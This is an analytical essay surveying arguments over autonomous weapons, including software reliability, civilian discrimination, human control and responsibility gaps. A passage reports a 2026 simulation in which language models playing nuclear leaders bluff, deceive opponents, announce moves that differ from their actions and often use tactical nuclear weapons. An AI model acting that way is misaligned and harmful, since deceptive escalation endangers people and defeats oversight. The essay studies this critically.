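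John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", drafted a reply a month later. In his notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science stops a large program from being reliable without a wartime test. Engineers could simulate conditions harsher than the real ones and prove parts of the program correct. His example was the software AT&T used when it switched the American telephone network to electronic exchanges. By his account, it had about ten million instructions, as many as SDI was expected to need, and it worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He added that a defence does not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

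The telephone example is weaker than it looks, because AT&T knew a great deal about how people make calls and its customers weren't trying to bring down the exchange. The point about deterrence is stronger. Parnas was judging the software against Reagan's promise, which required near perfection, but an attacker who expects to lose half his missiles may hesitate even if the defence is full of bugs. However, this argument does not apply to most autonomous weapons, because a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier kills people who would otherwise have been safe, while a missile shield that misses only lets through a warhead that was already coming.

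### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960, radar at the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland detected the moon, and the station reported it as a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who conferred about the warning decided not to believe it, knowing that the system was new, that relations with Moscow were fairly calm and that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York.

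Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked on computing and philosophy at Xerox and Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a mathematical proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. He was speaking to a congress of physicians against nuclear war.

Such a proof compares a specification, which describes what should happen, with a program, which describes how to make it happen. If the proof succeeds, anything that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Smith gave the example of a program that must split a number C into two factors, A and B. The specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program could return 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program could still return −1 and −14. Smith thought computer scientists should call this "relative consistency"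 instead of "correctness".

Both texts also depend on what Smith called a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that the program deals with. In the Thule designers' model, a strong radar echo meant missiles. Every model leaves things out, because a complete one would be too complicated to use. But a weapon acts on the real world, including the parts its designers left out. A proof doesn't show whether the model fits the world, and neither does a simulation, because its designers build it from the same model. The designers at Thule would have simulated missiles but not the moon, which their model left out.

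Smith's argument therefore limits both of McCarthy's remedies. Engineers can make a simulation harsher than they expect the war to be, but only in ways that occur to them. Nancy Leveson, an American specialist in system safety, reached a similar view by studying accidents. The blogger egdaylight quotes her as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements."

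Parnas had seen no proof of a program longer than 500 lines, while the machine-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines. That proof isn't about a weapon's software, but it makes length look like less of an obstacle than it did in 1985. It doesn't answer Smith's objection, because, as he noted, mathematics is a special case whose subject matter is more or less the models themselves. Early-warning software has to model the outside world, so it can have a flawless proof and still mistake the moon for a missile attack.

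Smith applied the same reasoning to people. Human thought also relies on partial models, so he found it as alarming to give a person a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe as to give a computer that long. The officers in 1960 did better than the radar because they had time and outside information. Smith suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons down. His argument supports human control even if minds are not superior to programs. But it applies only when people have time and outside information, and an officer approving a stream of computer-generated targets may have neither.

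### What "guilt" and "decision" mean in a program

Noel Sharkey's argument is much more directly about what machines lack. He and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with computers, wrote *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* in 2013. The title comes from Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, who had complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. These names described what the programmer hoped the code would do, and they misled people, most of all the programmer. McDermott advised calling the routine G0034 and seeing whether anybody still believed it understood.

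Their main example is Ronald Arkin's design for an ethical robot soldier, which includes a variable for guilt. Each time the robot commits what looks like an ethical violation, which it learns from people, the number V_guilt rises. The rule is:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = 0

Once the number passes a set maximum, the robot stops firing its weapon. Sharkey and Suchman compare this to a thermostat that shuts off the heat at a certain temperature. They suggest "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name.

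Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, extends the thermostat example. The owner of a care home saves money by turning down the heating until the residents develop hypothermia, and the law then forces him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the people who made him install it made the ethical decision. Suchman (2015), in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, makes a similar point about the phrase "decision to kill". When armies hand this decision to a machine, they replace deliberation with criteria that a computer can check.

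A misleading name doesn't make a machine worse at its job, and a thermostat keeps a room warm without caring about anyone in it. So this criticism can't show that a weapon will hit the wrong people, but it can help a buyer question a manufacturer's claims. If a manufacturer says that its robot recognizes surrender, the buyer should ask which signals the robot measures and how often people who give those signals are really surrendering.

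Sharkey also argues that robots lack three things they would need to tell civilians from combatants. The first is adequate sensors. A camera may be able to detect a human being but little more, and British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. The second is a definition of a civilian that can be written as a procedure for a computer. The law doesn't provide one, since the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as a person who is not a combatant. The third is the common sense to apply such a definition on a battlefield.

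The argument about definitions is the most dated. It rests on the assumption that a programmer must spell out what a civilian is. The network that learned to tell wolves from dogs had no definition of a dog. It learned from labelled pictures, though it learned the wrong way to tell them apart. Training moves Sharkey's difficulty from the definition to the labels. If lawyers disagree about whether a farmer carrying a rifle is a lawful target, the people who label the pictures will disagree too. Often the fact that matters isn't in the picture. A man on a roof with a telephone may be directing mortar fire or talking to his sister, and a sharper camera won't show which. Soldiers can't see this either, but they can sometimes wait, shout a warning or ask someone who knows the area.

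Sharkey divides the duty to keep civilian harm proportionate into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that will do the least incidental harm, and the American military already has software for this, called "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example, the right choice might mean that an attack near a school with 200 children kills 50 of them rather than all of them. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which requires weighing children's lives against a military advantage and judging whether the strike will turn the local population against the army.

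Nobody can measure a machine's error rate on the hard problem, because people have not agreed on the right answers. Better software is therefore less likely to overturn this part of Sharkey's case than any other. An army could avoid the problem by deciding in advance, for instance by ordering a weapon never to strike if it detects anyone within 300 metres who is not part of the target. The commander would then have made the hard decision, and the machine would only have to apply the rule. This might work at sea or in a desert, but in a city the rule would either stop the weapon from firing almost anywhere or force the commander to choose a looser one without knowing which cases it will cover.

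Sharkey qualified his scepticism. He wrote that human-level discrimination "may be computationally intractable", and admitted in a footnote that some unexpected event could change his mind. He expected only limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Image recognition has advanced much faster than that. He argued more firmly that nobody could rely on such progress when civilians' lives were at stake, which was plainly true in 2012.

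### Cummings on tasks and uncertainty

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) sorts tasks by the kind of reasoning they need, rather than addressing whether machines understand in general. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who had been one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots, adapted the scheme from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen.

| Kind of reasoning | What it involves | Example |
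|---|---|---|
| Skill | A practised response to what the senses or sensors report | Keeping an aircraft level |
| Rule | Following a stored procedure | Working through a checklist after a fire warning |
| Knowledge | Making a plan when no procedure fits | Landing an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after both engines failed |
| Expertise | Fast judgment when almost everything is uncertain | Deciding whether to release a weapon in a confused situation |

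Uncertainty increases down the table, and machines do best where it is low. Cummings thought an autonomous drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base, and she noted that many countries already had missiles that did so. She did not think a drone could establish that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. She wrote that algorithms are brittle because they consider only the variables their designers thought of. One well-known system of the time, trained on ten million images, correctly named only 15.8 per cent of objects when choosing from about 22,000 categories.

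She put a time frame on most of these claims. She said that expert reasoning was beyond computers "for now" and that it would be several years before a drone could judge whether a target met the criteria for attack. She understood why people wanted a ban but warned that it would need careful drafting, because a missile's guidance system can closely resemble a delivery drone's.

Two years later, she argued against human control as it usually works. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, she called meaningful human control "illusory". In her view, operators with too much information and very little time are not really in control, and their mistakes kill people. She wanted weapons that make fewer mistakes than humans and are certified before use.

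Cummings's later paper seems to reverse her earlier position. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, she asks governments to keep generative AI out of the control of any weapon. Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot, that produces text, images or other content from patterns in its training data. Its answers are sometimes made up, an error researchers call hallucination. Developers often use generative AI in the hope that it can handle uncertain situations, but hallucinations add to the uncertainty. Cummings doesn't expect human supervisors to catch them in time, because people under time pressure tend to accept what the computer recommends.

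Some of her evidence is already out of date. She reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, made a workable plan in about 12 per cent of attempts. In another study she cites, it found a route on a grid in 10.3 per cent of cases, or 14.7 per cent with help picturing the grid. She also lists mathematics among the weaknesses of generative AI, a claim that the proofs of 2026 have refuted.

Her evidence from self-driving cars does not depend on GPT-4. In March 2023 a Cruise self-driving car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car's sensors detected the bus, which had two rigid halves connected by a flexible joint, but the software effectively filtered out the rear half. Failures to detect an object account for about 10 per cent of the crashes in the federal data. Roughly twice as many happen because the car brakes for something that isn't there and another vehicle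 hits it from behind. A weapon that detected a target that wasn't there would fire at empty space or at whatever else was in that spot.

Cummings considers it impossible to stop hallucinations, so she wants developers to be able to predict when they are likely. If a car tends to see phantom objects in tunnels because of the shadows, its makers can fit brighter headlights. A system that fails once in ten thousand attempts, at unpredictable moments, would not meet her condition, while one that fails more often but only in known circumstances might. The age of her statistics therefore weakens her argument less than one would expect. The argument also fits her 2019 call for certification, since an inspector can't certify a weapon without knowing when it fails. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also argued that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

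Cummings acknowledges a difficulty that Parnas would have recognized. Engineers learned how often self-driving cars brake for no reason only by putting the cars on public roads, and a weapon that learns the same way has to make its early mistakes in a war. She proposes physical test ranges, and in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* she warns that relying on simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights.

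Testing a weapon on a range is better than testing it in simulation because the sunlight and dust are real, but it takes many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that the weapon makes fewer than one error in a thousand attacks, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. Those results may no longer apply if an enemy repaints its trucks.

The enemy may also interfere with the model itself. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that people worried about AI and national security have focused on whether it could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and have neglected how armies already use it for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Commercial foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks, contain personal data that can help an army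 find people, and nobody has a dependable way to prevent this. Putting these models into military systems also gives attackers new ways to compromise those systems. *Mind the Gap* concludes that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data apart from commercial foundation models.

A ban on autonomous weapons would leave much of this risk in place because it would not cover decision-support systems. If an enemy has tampered with the model such a system uses, the officer who approves its targets sees a list that looks like any other.

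### Whether a machine could command

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, two British scholars of strategy, applied the sceptical argument to generals in a 2023 article, *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that machine learning works by induction, or generalizing from many past cases, while command requires abduction, or forming a new hypothesis to explain facts that are few and puzzling.

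Suppose the enemy's guns fall silent. Induction suggests that they are short of shells, because that was the reason in most past battles. A good commander might instead use abduction and guess that the enemy is moving the guns for an attack elsewhere, because a prisoner has mentioned a bridge. Hunter and Bowen hold that no amount of data or computing power turns induction into abduction, so more advanced versions of the same technology will not produce a machine fit to command.

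The distinction between the two kinds of reasoning is sound, but it doesn't follow that a system trained by induction can only perform induction. Its abilities after training have to be tested by experiment. The AI systems that formulated their own conjectures in mathematics, and the one that found a strange new code for the Unique Games Conjecture, were producing hypotheses by any ordinary standard. Hunter and Bowen could make the weaker claim that a mathematician can check a conjecture before relying on it, while a general may learn that a guess was wrong only by losing the battle. That is a good reason for caution, but it applies to human generals too.

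Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, has run simulated wars with language models in command. He had earlier written in *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?* that nuclear weapons were arguably less revolutionary than AI because they did not change the psychology of strategy. But in *I, Warbot*, which he discussed with the Carnegie Council (2021), he expected machines to be much better at tactics than at strategy, which depends on imagination and on working out what other people are thinking.

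His 2026 study, *AI Arms and Influence*, gave a more mixed picture. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

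At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent, even when it was losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. The models also bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

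These results count against the claim that machines can't do strategy because they can't model other minds, since the models did it well enough to deceive each other. The results are still not reassuring, because a player can read its opponent well and still start a nuclear war. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines should also worry anyone who certifies such systems, because a tester who had watched only the open-ended games would have called it cautious.

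The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence about real crises, because the games offered nuclear weapons as one option among many and the players had no cities to lose. It would be more informative alongside results from experienced officials playing the same games. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that nobody has data from nuclear wars on which to train a model, and that AI does not have the role in practice that such studies give it. An American law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. These are good reasons to doubt that a language model will fire a missile, but they offer less reassurance about how a model might influence a president who asks it for advice with twenty minutes to decide.

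### Arkin's reply

People misjudge situations too, and Arkin built his case for robot soldiers on this in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. According to Schieman's summary in *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Arkin argues that soldiers often break the laws of war, so a robot would be worth building if it did better than they do, even if it weren't perfect. Arkin cites a US Army survey of soldiers back from Iraq, some of whom were tolerant of abuse and torture. A robot's makers could build it without anger or fear, give it better sensors, and make it more cautious about harming bystanders.

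Arkin's argument is a strong reply to anyone who objects to autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes. If a robot would kill fewer civilians than a platoon of frightened young soldiers, its lack of understanding seems a poor reason to send the soldiers instead. Sharkey and Suchman grant that people often fail but deny that this justifies more automation. They would rather train and supervise soldiers better. That is worth doing anyway, but it answers Arkin only if it saves as many lives as the robots would.

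The critics' better answer to Arkin is that he had not shown that such robots were possible. According to Sharkey, the proposed software could not tell a baby from a wounded soldier without other systems that someone else had yet to develop.

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at West Point, replies that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires. He thinks people underestimate how hard it is to understand the law. A computer command such as "if the value is 1, write 0" leaves nothing to interpret, while a rule such as "treat people with respect" covers countless situations that nobody has listed. The laws of war fall between the two. Schieman leaves open whether machines will learn to follow them. But understanding the law is different from obeying it, and civilians benefit more from soldiers' obedience.

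Arkin's comparison also needs to consider how mistakes are distributed, not just their average rate. In 100 battles with 500 decisions to fire in each, soldiers who got 2 per cent wrong would make 1,000 mistakes, or about ten per battle. A program that got 1 per cent wrong would make only 500, but they could all come in one battle if low winter sun caused the same error in every copy. Most people would hesitate to buy that program, even though it halves the total. Soldiers' mistakes aren't independent either, because they share prejudices and bad orders, but thousands of soldiers rarely misread the same shadow at once. Armies could reduce the danger by using several different programs, or by having someone who can stop the attack after the first few mistakes.

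Greater accuracy would answer some of the sceptics' objections and leave others standing.

| Objection | Would greater accuracy answer it? |
|---|---|
| The weapon cannot tell civilians from fighters (Sharkey) | Yes, where the difference is visible |
| Nobody can predict when the system will fail (Cummings) | Only if its remaining errors become predictable |
| The designers' model leaves something out (Smith) | No, though experience in the field makes such gaps rarer |
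| There is no agreed answer on whether an attack is proportionate (*Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*) | No, because there is nothing to measure accuracy against |
| A machine should not take the decision to kill a person (ICRC) | No |

The objection in the last row comes from *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC's blog. The essay argues that talk of thresholds and acceptable risk hides what people are really deciding, and that when a machine kills someone, the person who authorized the killing never has to face it. It quotes the UN Secretary-General, who called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed".

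No test result could refute this moral objection, so unlike Cummings's argument, it can support a permanent ban. But if a machine would kill half as many civilians as soldiers do, defenders of the objection have to accept the extra deaths or argue that the ban prevents worse harm elsewhere. The objection also covers fewer weapons than many campaigners want. An objection to machines that choose which people die doesn't obviously apply to a missile that targets radars, although people may be standing next to the radar. For such weapons, the sceptic has to go back to arguing about errors.

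## The argument that machines are not agents

When a weapon kills the wrong people, someone should be held responsible. Nearly everyone agrees that the machine cannot be, because it is not a moral agent. It doesn't choose its own ends, understand that it has done wrong or deserve blame. Some writers conclude that responsibility stays with the people who build and use the weapon, as with a rifle, and that autonomous weapons raise no new problem. Others conclude that if the machine cannot be held responsible and its makers could not foresee what it would do, perhaps nobody can be. The two groups disagree more about how to treat behaviour that no person intended or predicted than about machines themselves.

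### The weapon as a tool

Marks compares AI to a toaster, which he considers blameless whether someone uses it to make toast or to electrocute a person in the bath. He applies this reasoning to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other. He holds the programmer responsible for the outcome if software controls the switch.

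Marks then sorts bad outcomes by their causes. An evil programmer's machine will do evil things, and a stupid programmer's machine may do stupid things. Even a good programmer will get unexpected results. If neither carelessness nor stupidity caused the result, he calls it an accident and adds that "accidents happen."

Marks accepts that responsibility gaps can occur but doesn't find them troubling. That is reasonable if they are rare. But he also argues that contingencies grow exponentially with complexity, and if he is right, blameless accidents should become more common in the most complex weapons.

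*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes a similar argument from moral philosophy. It holds that moral autonomy requires the ability to choose one's own principles and goals, while robots get their goals from people. Robots can therefore malfunction or make mistakes, but they can't commit war crimes. The article also draws on the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who argued in 2010 that drones, like spears, guns and tanks before them, keep soldiers out of harm's way. In his view this justifies their use, provided the war is just. But calling a wrongful killing a malfunction only clears the robot of guilt and doesn't help estimate how often such killings will happen.

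The tool view also supports a case against a ban. Callender (2017) made this case in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. He was responding to *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill senators and student protesters. Callender argued that the villains were the people who sent the drones, and that nobody wants to ban trucks even though jihadists have driven them into crowds. He thought a ban would restrain only law-abiding countries, and preferred rules for design, testing and use like the Pentagon's.

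Callender also claimed that the drones in the film seemed to respect two principles of the laws of war, distinction and proportionality, because they killed only the people their controllers had selected. He confused obeying the user with obeying the law. Distinction means separating military targets from civilians, and a student protester is a civilian however accurately the drone finds her.

The comparison with trucks is also weaker than it looks, because trucks have many peaceful uses and a driver steers each one. The anti-personnel mine is a closer comparison. Most countries have banned it by treaty, although nobody thinks a mine is an agent. Even if an autonomous weapon is only a tool, governments still have to decide whether armies should have it.

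### What "autonomy" means

Part of the dispute comes from the word "autonomous". Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, criticized a 2015 open letter in which thousands of AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Ganascia and his colleagues noted that an "autonomous weapon" could be a machine that reacts to a set signal, one that adjusts its path towards a target it has recognized, or one that searches an area for a certain kind of target. They suggested asking instead which functions a computer performs and how it shares control with an operator during a mission. They also objected to the phrase "killer robot", when nobody speaks of a "killer missile", because it suggests a machine that intends to kill and knows it is doing so.

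Ganascia and his co-authors make their most useful observation about how people designate targets. For centuries a soldier aimed at a particular thing, but with an autonomous weapon, someone describes the target in advance by a rule, and the weapon attacks whatever fits. An archer who shoots at a man has made a decision about that man, even if he is wrong about who the man is, whereas an officer who approves a rule has made a decision about everything it will match, including people and objects the officer has never seen. Unforeseen killings are therefore possible even if the machine has no agency. Yet they later describe the novelty of such weapons as a matter of range, like that of the bow or the musket, which overlooks this point.

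Ganascia and colleagues doubted that autonomous weapons would arrive soon. To follow the law, a weapon would need a mathematical description of its surroundings, a way to recognize them from sensor data, and a way to check its actions against principles such as proportionality. If people looking at photographs can't tell child soldiers from children playing at war, a machine trained on the same photographs won't be able to either. The group thought these problems might delay the weapons indefinitely. But the problems only obstruct building a weapon that follows the law reliably, and an army can deploy one that doesn't.

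They also wrote that a ban already existed because the Pentagon had adopted a ten-year moratorium in 2012. In fact, Directive 3000.09 set up a review in which senior officials could approve new autonomous weapons.

### Matthias and the loss of control

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), an article mostly about civilian machines. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle properly and it burns down his house, he is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

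No manual can list everything that a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It drives into a hole, although the operator gave no command to do so. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision depended on what the vehicle recorded after landing. In another example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. This could happen even if someone had proved that the lift would eventually minimise the average waiting time.

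Matthias describes how programmers lose control as their methods change. In a conventional program, they write every statement and can trace every error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it on examples. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, sometimes while in use, and it has to make mistakes to improve. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program.

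He concludes that it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control, but that society needs these machines too much to give them up, so morality and law will have to adapt.

The lift in Matthias's example has to keep learning because the traffic in the building keeps changing, but an army can train a weapon, stop its learning and test the version it will use. Although that version may still do something unexpected, it is the one the testers examined. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without advertising its dangers. This concession is significant because people who can't predict a machine's particular mistakes may still know that it will make some.

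### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) uses a similar idea to argue against deploying autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI knows that the soldiers want to surrender and has reasons for killing them, such as the cost of guarding prisoners or a wish to frighten others. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified anyone. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

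Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Armies owe their enemies at least this much respect, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. A weapon is immoral if it typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes, but not if this happens only in an occasional accident. He thinks this lack of responsibility is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

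He then considers who might be responsible for the bombing.

- **The programmers** are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. And the more the system learns from its own experience, the less its choices reflect their work. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
- **The commanding officer** took a risk by launching the aircraft, as an officer does by firing long-range artillery that may miss. Sparrow accepts this comparison if the weapon is merely unpredictable. But if it really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and punishing the officer becomes unfair.
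- **The machine** can be responsible only if people can punish it, which requires it to suffer in a way that they take seriously. If they later found it innocent, they would have to feel that they had wronged it. A machine like that would be a person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone the danger.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to bear full responsibility. He expects autonomous weapons to reach this middle ground and stay there for the foreseeable future. An army that uses them will then wrong either its victims, by leaving nobody to answer for their deaths, or the officer it blames.

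Requiring a person to approve each attack would help in the short term. But Sparrow points out that a fighter pilot may rely on a computer that labels other aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it isn't obvious that the pilot is to blame for shooting, so a responsibility gap could also arise with decision-support systems.

The comparison with child soldiers also supports the opposite conclusion. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children and using them in fighting. The court could hold him responsible for putting children into battle without deciding who was to blame for each shot they fired. An officer who deploys a weapon that nobody adequately controls could be responsible in the same way.

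Sparrow's argument also requires the machine to have some agency. He supposes that it has something like beliefs and desires and acts on reasons of its own. Someone who thinks machines have no agency at all can't use this argument against autonomous weapons, and has to treat them as very complicated artillery. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Sparrow (2016) himself later suspected, in *Robots and respect*, that the argument depends on a richer kind of autonomy than some planned weapons will have, since these seem likely to have no agency at all.

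### Who could answer for the weapon

Armies usually reply that the commander accepts the risk. If tests show that one attack in 200 hits the wrong object, an officer who orders 400 attacks should expect about two errors, and the chance of at least one is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.995^400). Nobody can say which attacks will go wrong, but the officer can still answer for deciding that the operation was worth two such errors. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine won't err. But people are responsible for risks they knowingly take even without such a guarantee; otherwise, nobody would be responsible for a stray shell.

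This reply works only if the error rate from the tests still applies in war. Suppose the weapon was tested in summer and mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in snow. The officer then ran a different risk from the one they accepted. The testers may be to blame for not trying snow, or an official for approving the weapon without asking. If so, there is no gap, although it may take an inquiry to find out who was at fault. A gap remains only for errors that no reasonable investigation would have discovered. Neither Matthias nor Sparrow tries to answer how many errors are like that, which is partly an empirical question.

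A government could also close the gap by law. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the philosopher John Danaher's worry that people who want to punish someone for a robot's actions will look for a scapegoat. Under strict liability, officers who order the use of robots would be liable for any improper harm the robots caused, even if the officers were not at fault, which would give them good reason to use the robots cautiously. This seems fair if the penalty is compensation paid by the state, since companies already pay for some harms even when they were not careless. Imprisoning a blameless lieutenant who was ordered to launch the weapon would be much harder to defend.

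Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for the robots in advance. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because that person would have volunteered. A defence minister who had made such a promise would probably also read the robots' test reports carefully. But agreeing to take the blame for a massacre isn't the same as being guilty of it, and the victims' families may not see the two as equivalent. Santoni de Sio (2021) separates several kinds of responsibility gap. This distinction is useful because a law can settle who must pay and who must explain what happened, even when nobody is morally to blame.

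The Gradient article itself proposes that punishing the robot may not be absurd, because a robot that works among people would need to correct itself when they criticize it. The article calls the internal state that prompts these corrections "machine guilt" and says it need not involve pain. Most armies would call such correction retraining, so McDermott's warning about hopeful names in computer programs seems to apply to this term.

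People may nonetheless blame machines readily. In a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues, described in The Gradient, participants had to find seven hidden items while a robot called Robovie kept score. The task was easy and everyone found all seven, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. The experimenters were secretly controlling the robot, though 71 per cent of participants thought it was acting on its own. Afterwards, 65 per cent held it at least partly accountable, while nobody held a vending machine accountable at all. An officer who wanted to escape blame could exploit this tendency, but insisting that the weapon is only a tool makes that harder.

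### Rules and reasons

In 2015 Strawser, who had earlier defended drones, joined Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins in an argument against autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on a responsibility gap. The argument has two parts, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains the first, known as the anti-codifiability objection. A robot follows step-by-step instructions, so to copy human moral judgment it would need that judgment as an exhaustive list of principles. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that no such list is possible, because no set of rules written beforehand can capture what a person with good judgment would notice in every situation.

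The Gradient replies that this is an outdated picture of AI, because a neural network learns from examples and doesn't need a list of principles. The engineer Noah Goodall has suggested training self-driving cars on recordings and simulations of crashes and near misses, with people scoring how morally acceptable each outcome was. An army could do the same with recordings of battles.

This is a good reply to the claim that a machine needs written rules, but the scored examples are also a specification, with the same weaknesses as labelled pictures of civilians. If morality can't be codified, every specification is incomplete, whether it consists of rules or examples. Eventually the weapon will meet a case that its makers would have judged differently if they had thought of it. The objection therefore implies that specification failures will occur, but not how often.

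Marks illustrates the problem with a rule from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. In his example, a gunman leaves a church where he has just shot the worshippers, and a police officer fires a stun gun at him. A nearby robot follows the rule and deflects the shot, so the killer escapes. Marks proposes that people amend the rule. He notes that laws have the same defect, and that this is one reason for having courts. But a court can usually consider a law's purpose before applying it to an unusual case, whereas a weapon that applies a bad rule may kill someone before anyone can reconsider.

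Sparrow argues that designing a weapon to ask a person about hard cases won't work, because recognizing that a case is morally difficult takes the same kind of judgment as resolving it. That seems too strong. A weapon could have a simple instruction to call for help whenever it detects anything outside a short list of familiar objects. It would ask too often and miss hard cases that look ordinary, but it would catch some. It would also need a working radio link and time to wait for an answer, and armies often want autonomy because they expect to have neither.

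Incomplete rules do less harm in some settings than in others. Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might reliably tell military from civilian targets underwater, in air combat, or among tanks in a defined area. Surrender would still be difficult to recognize. A warship holed below the waterline, whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat, is no longer a threat, but on radar it may look the same as one still fighting.

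The other part of the argument by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concerns motives. They compare autonomous weapons to a soldier who fights out of racial hatred but kills only lawful targets. Most people would think it wrong to send him to fight. They argue that a machine has no bad motives but also lacks good ones, since it doesn't act for moral reasons at all. This objection would apply even to a weapon that worked exactly as expected. But they allow that other considerations may outweigh it, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, so a government could accept the whole argument and still buy the weapons.

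### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's 2016 argument also applies to weapons that rarely make mistakes. It builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, people must treat those they attack as persons. A soldier who spares a civilian or shoots an enemy fighter responds to something about that person. Sparrow writes that when a machine chooses the target, in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live.

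Sparrow sees that his argument works best if the machine does the killing. If it is only a tool, the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. That officer may not know who the victim will be, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't either, and a soldier who lays a mine can't know who will step on it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a published reply to Sparrow, argues that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have found it hard to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

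Sparrow answers that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Societies partly determine which acts express contempt. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. In his view, most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin.

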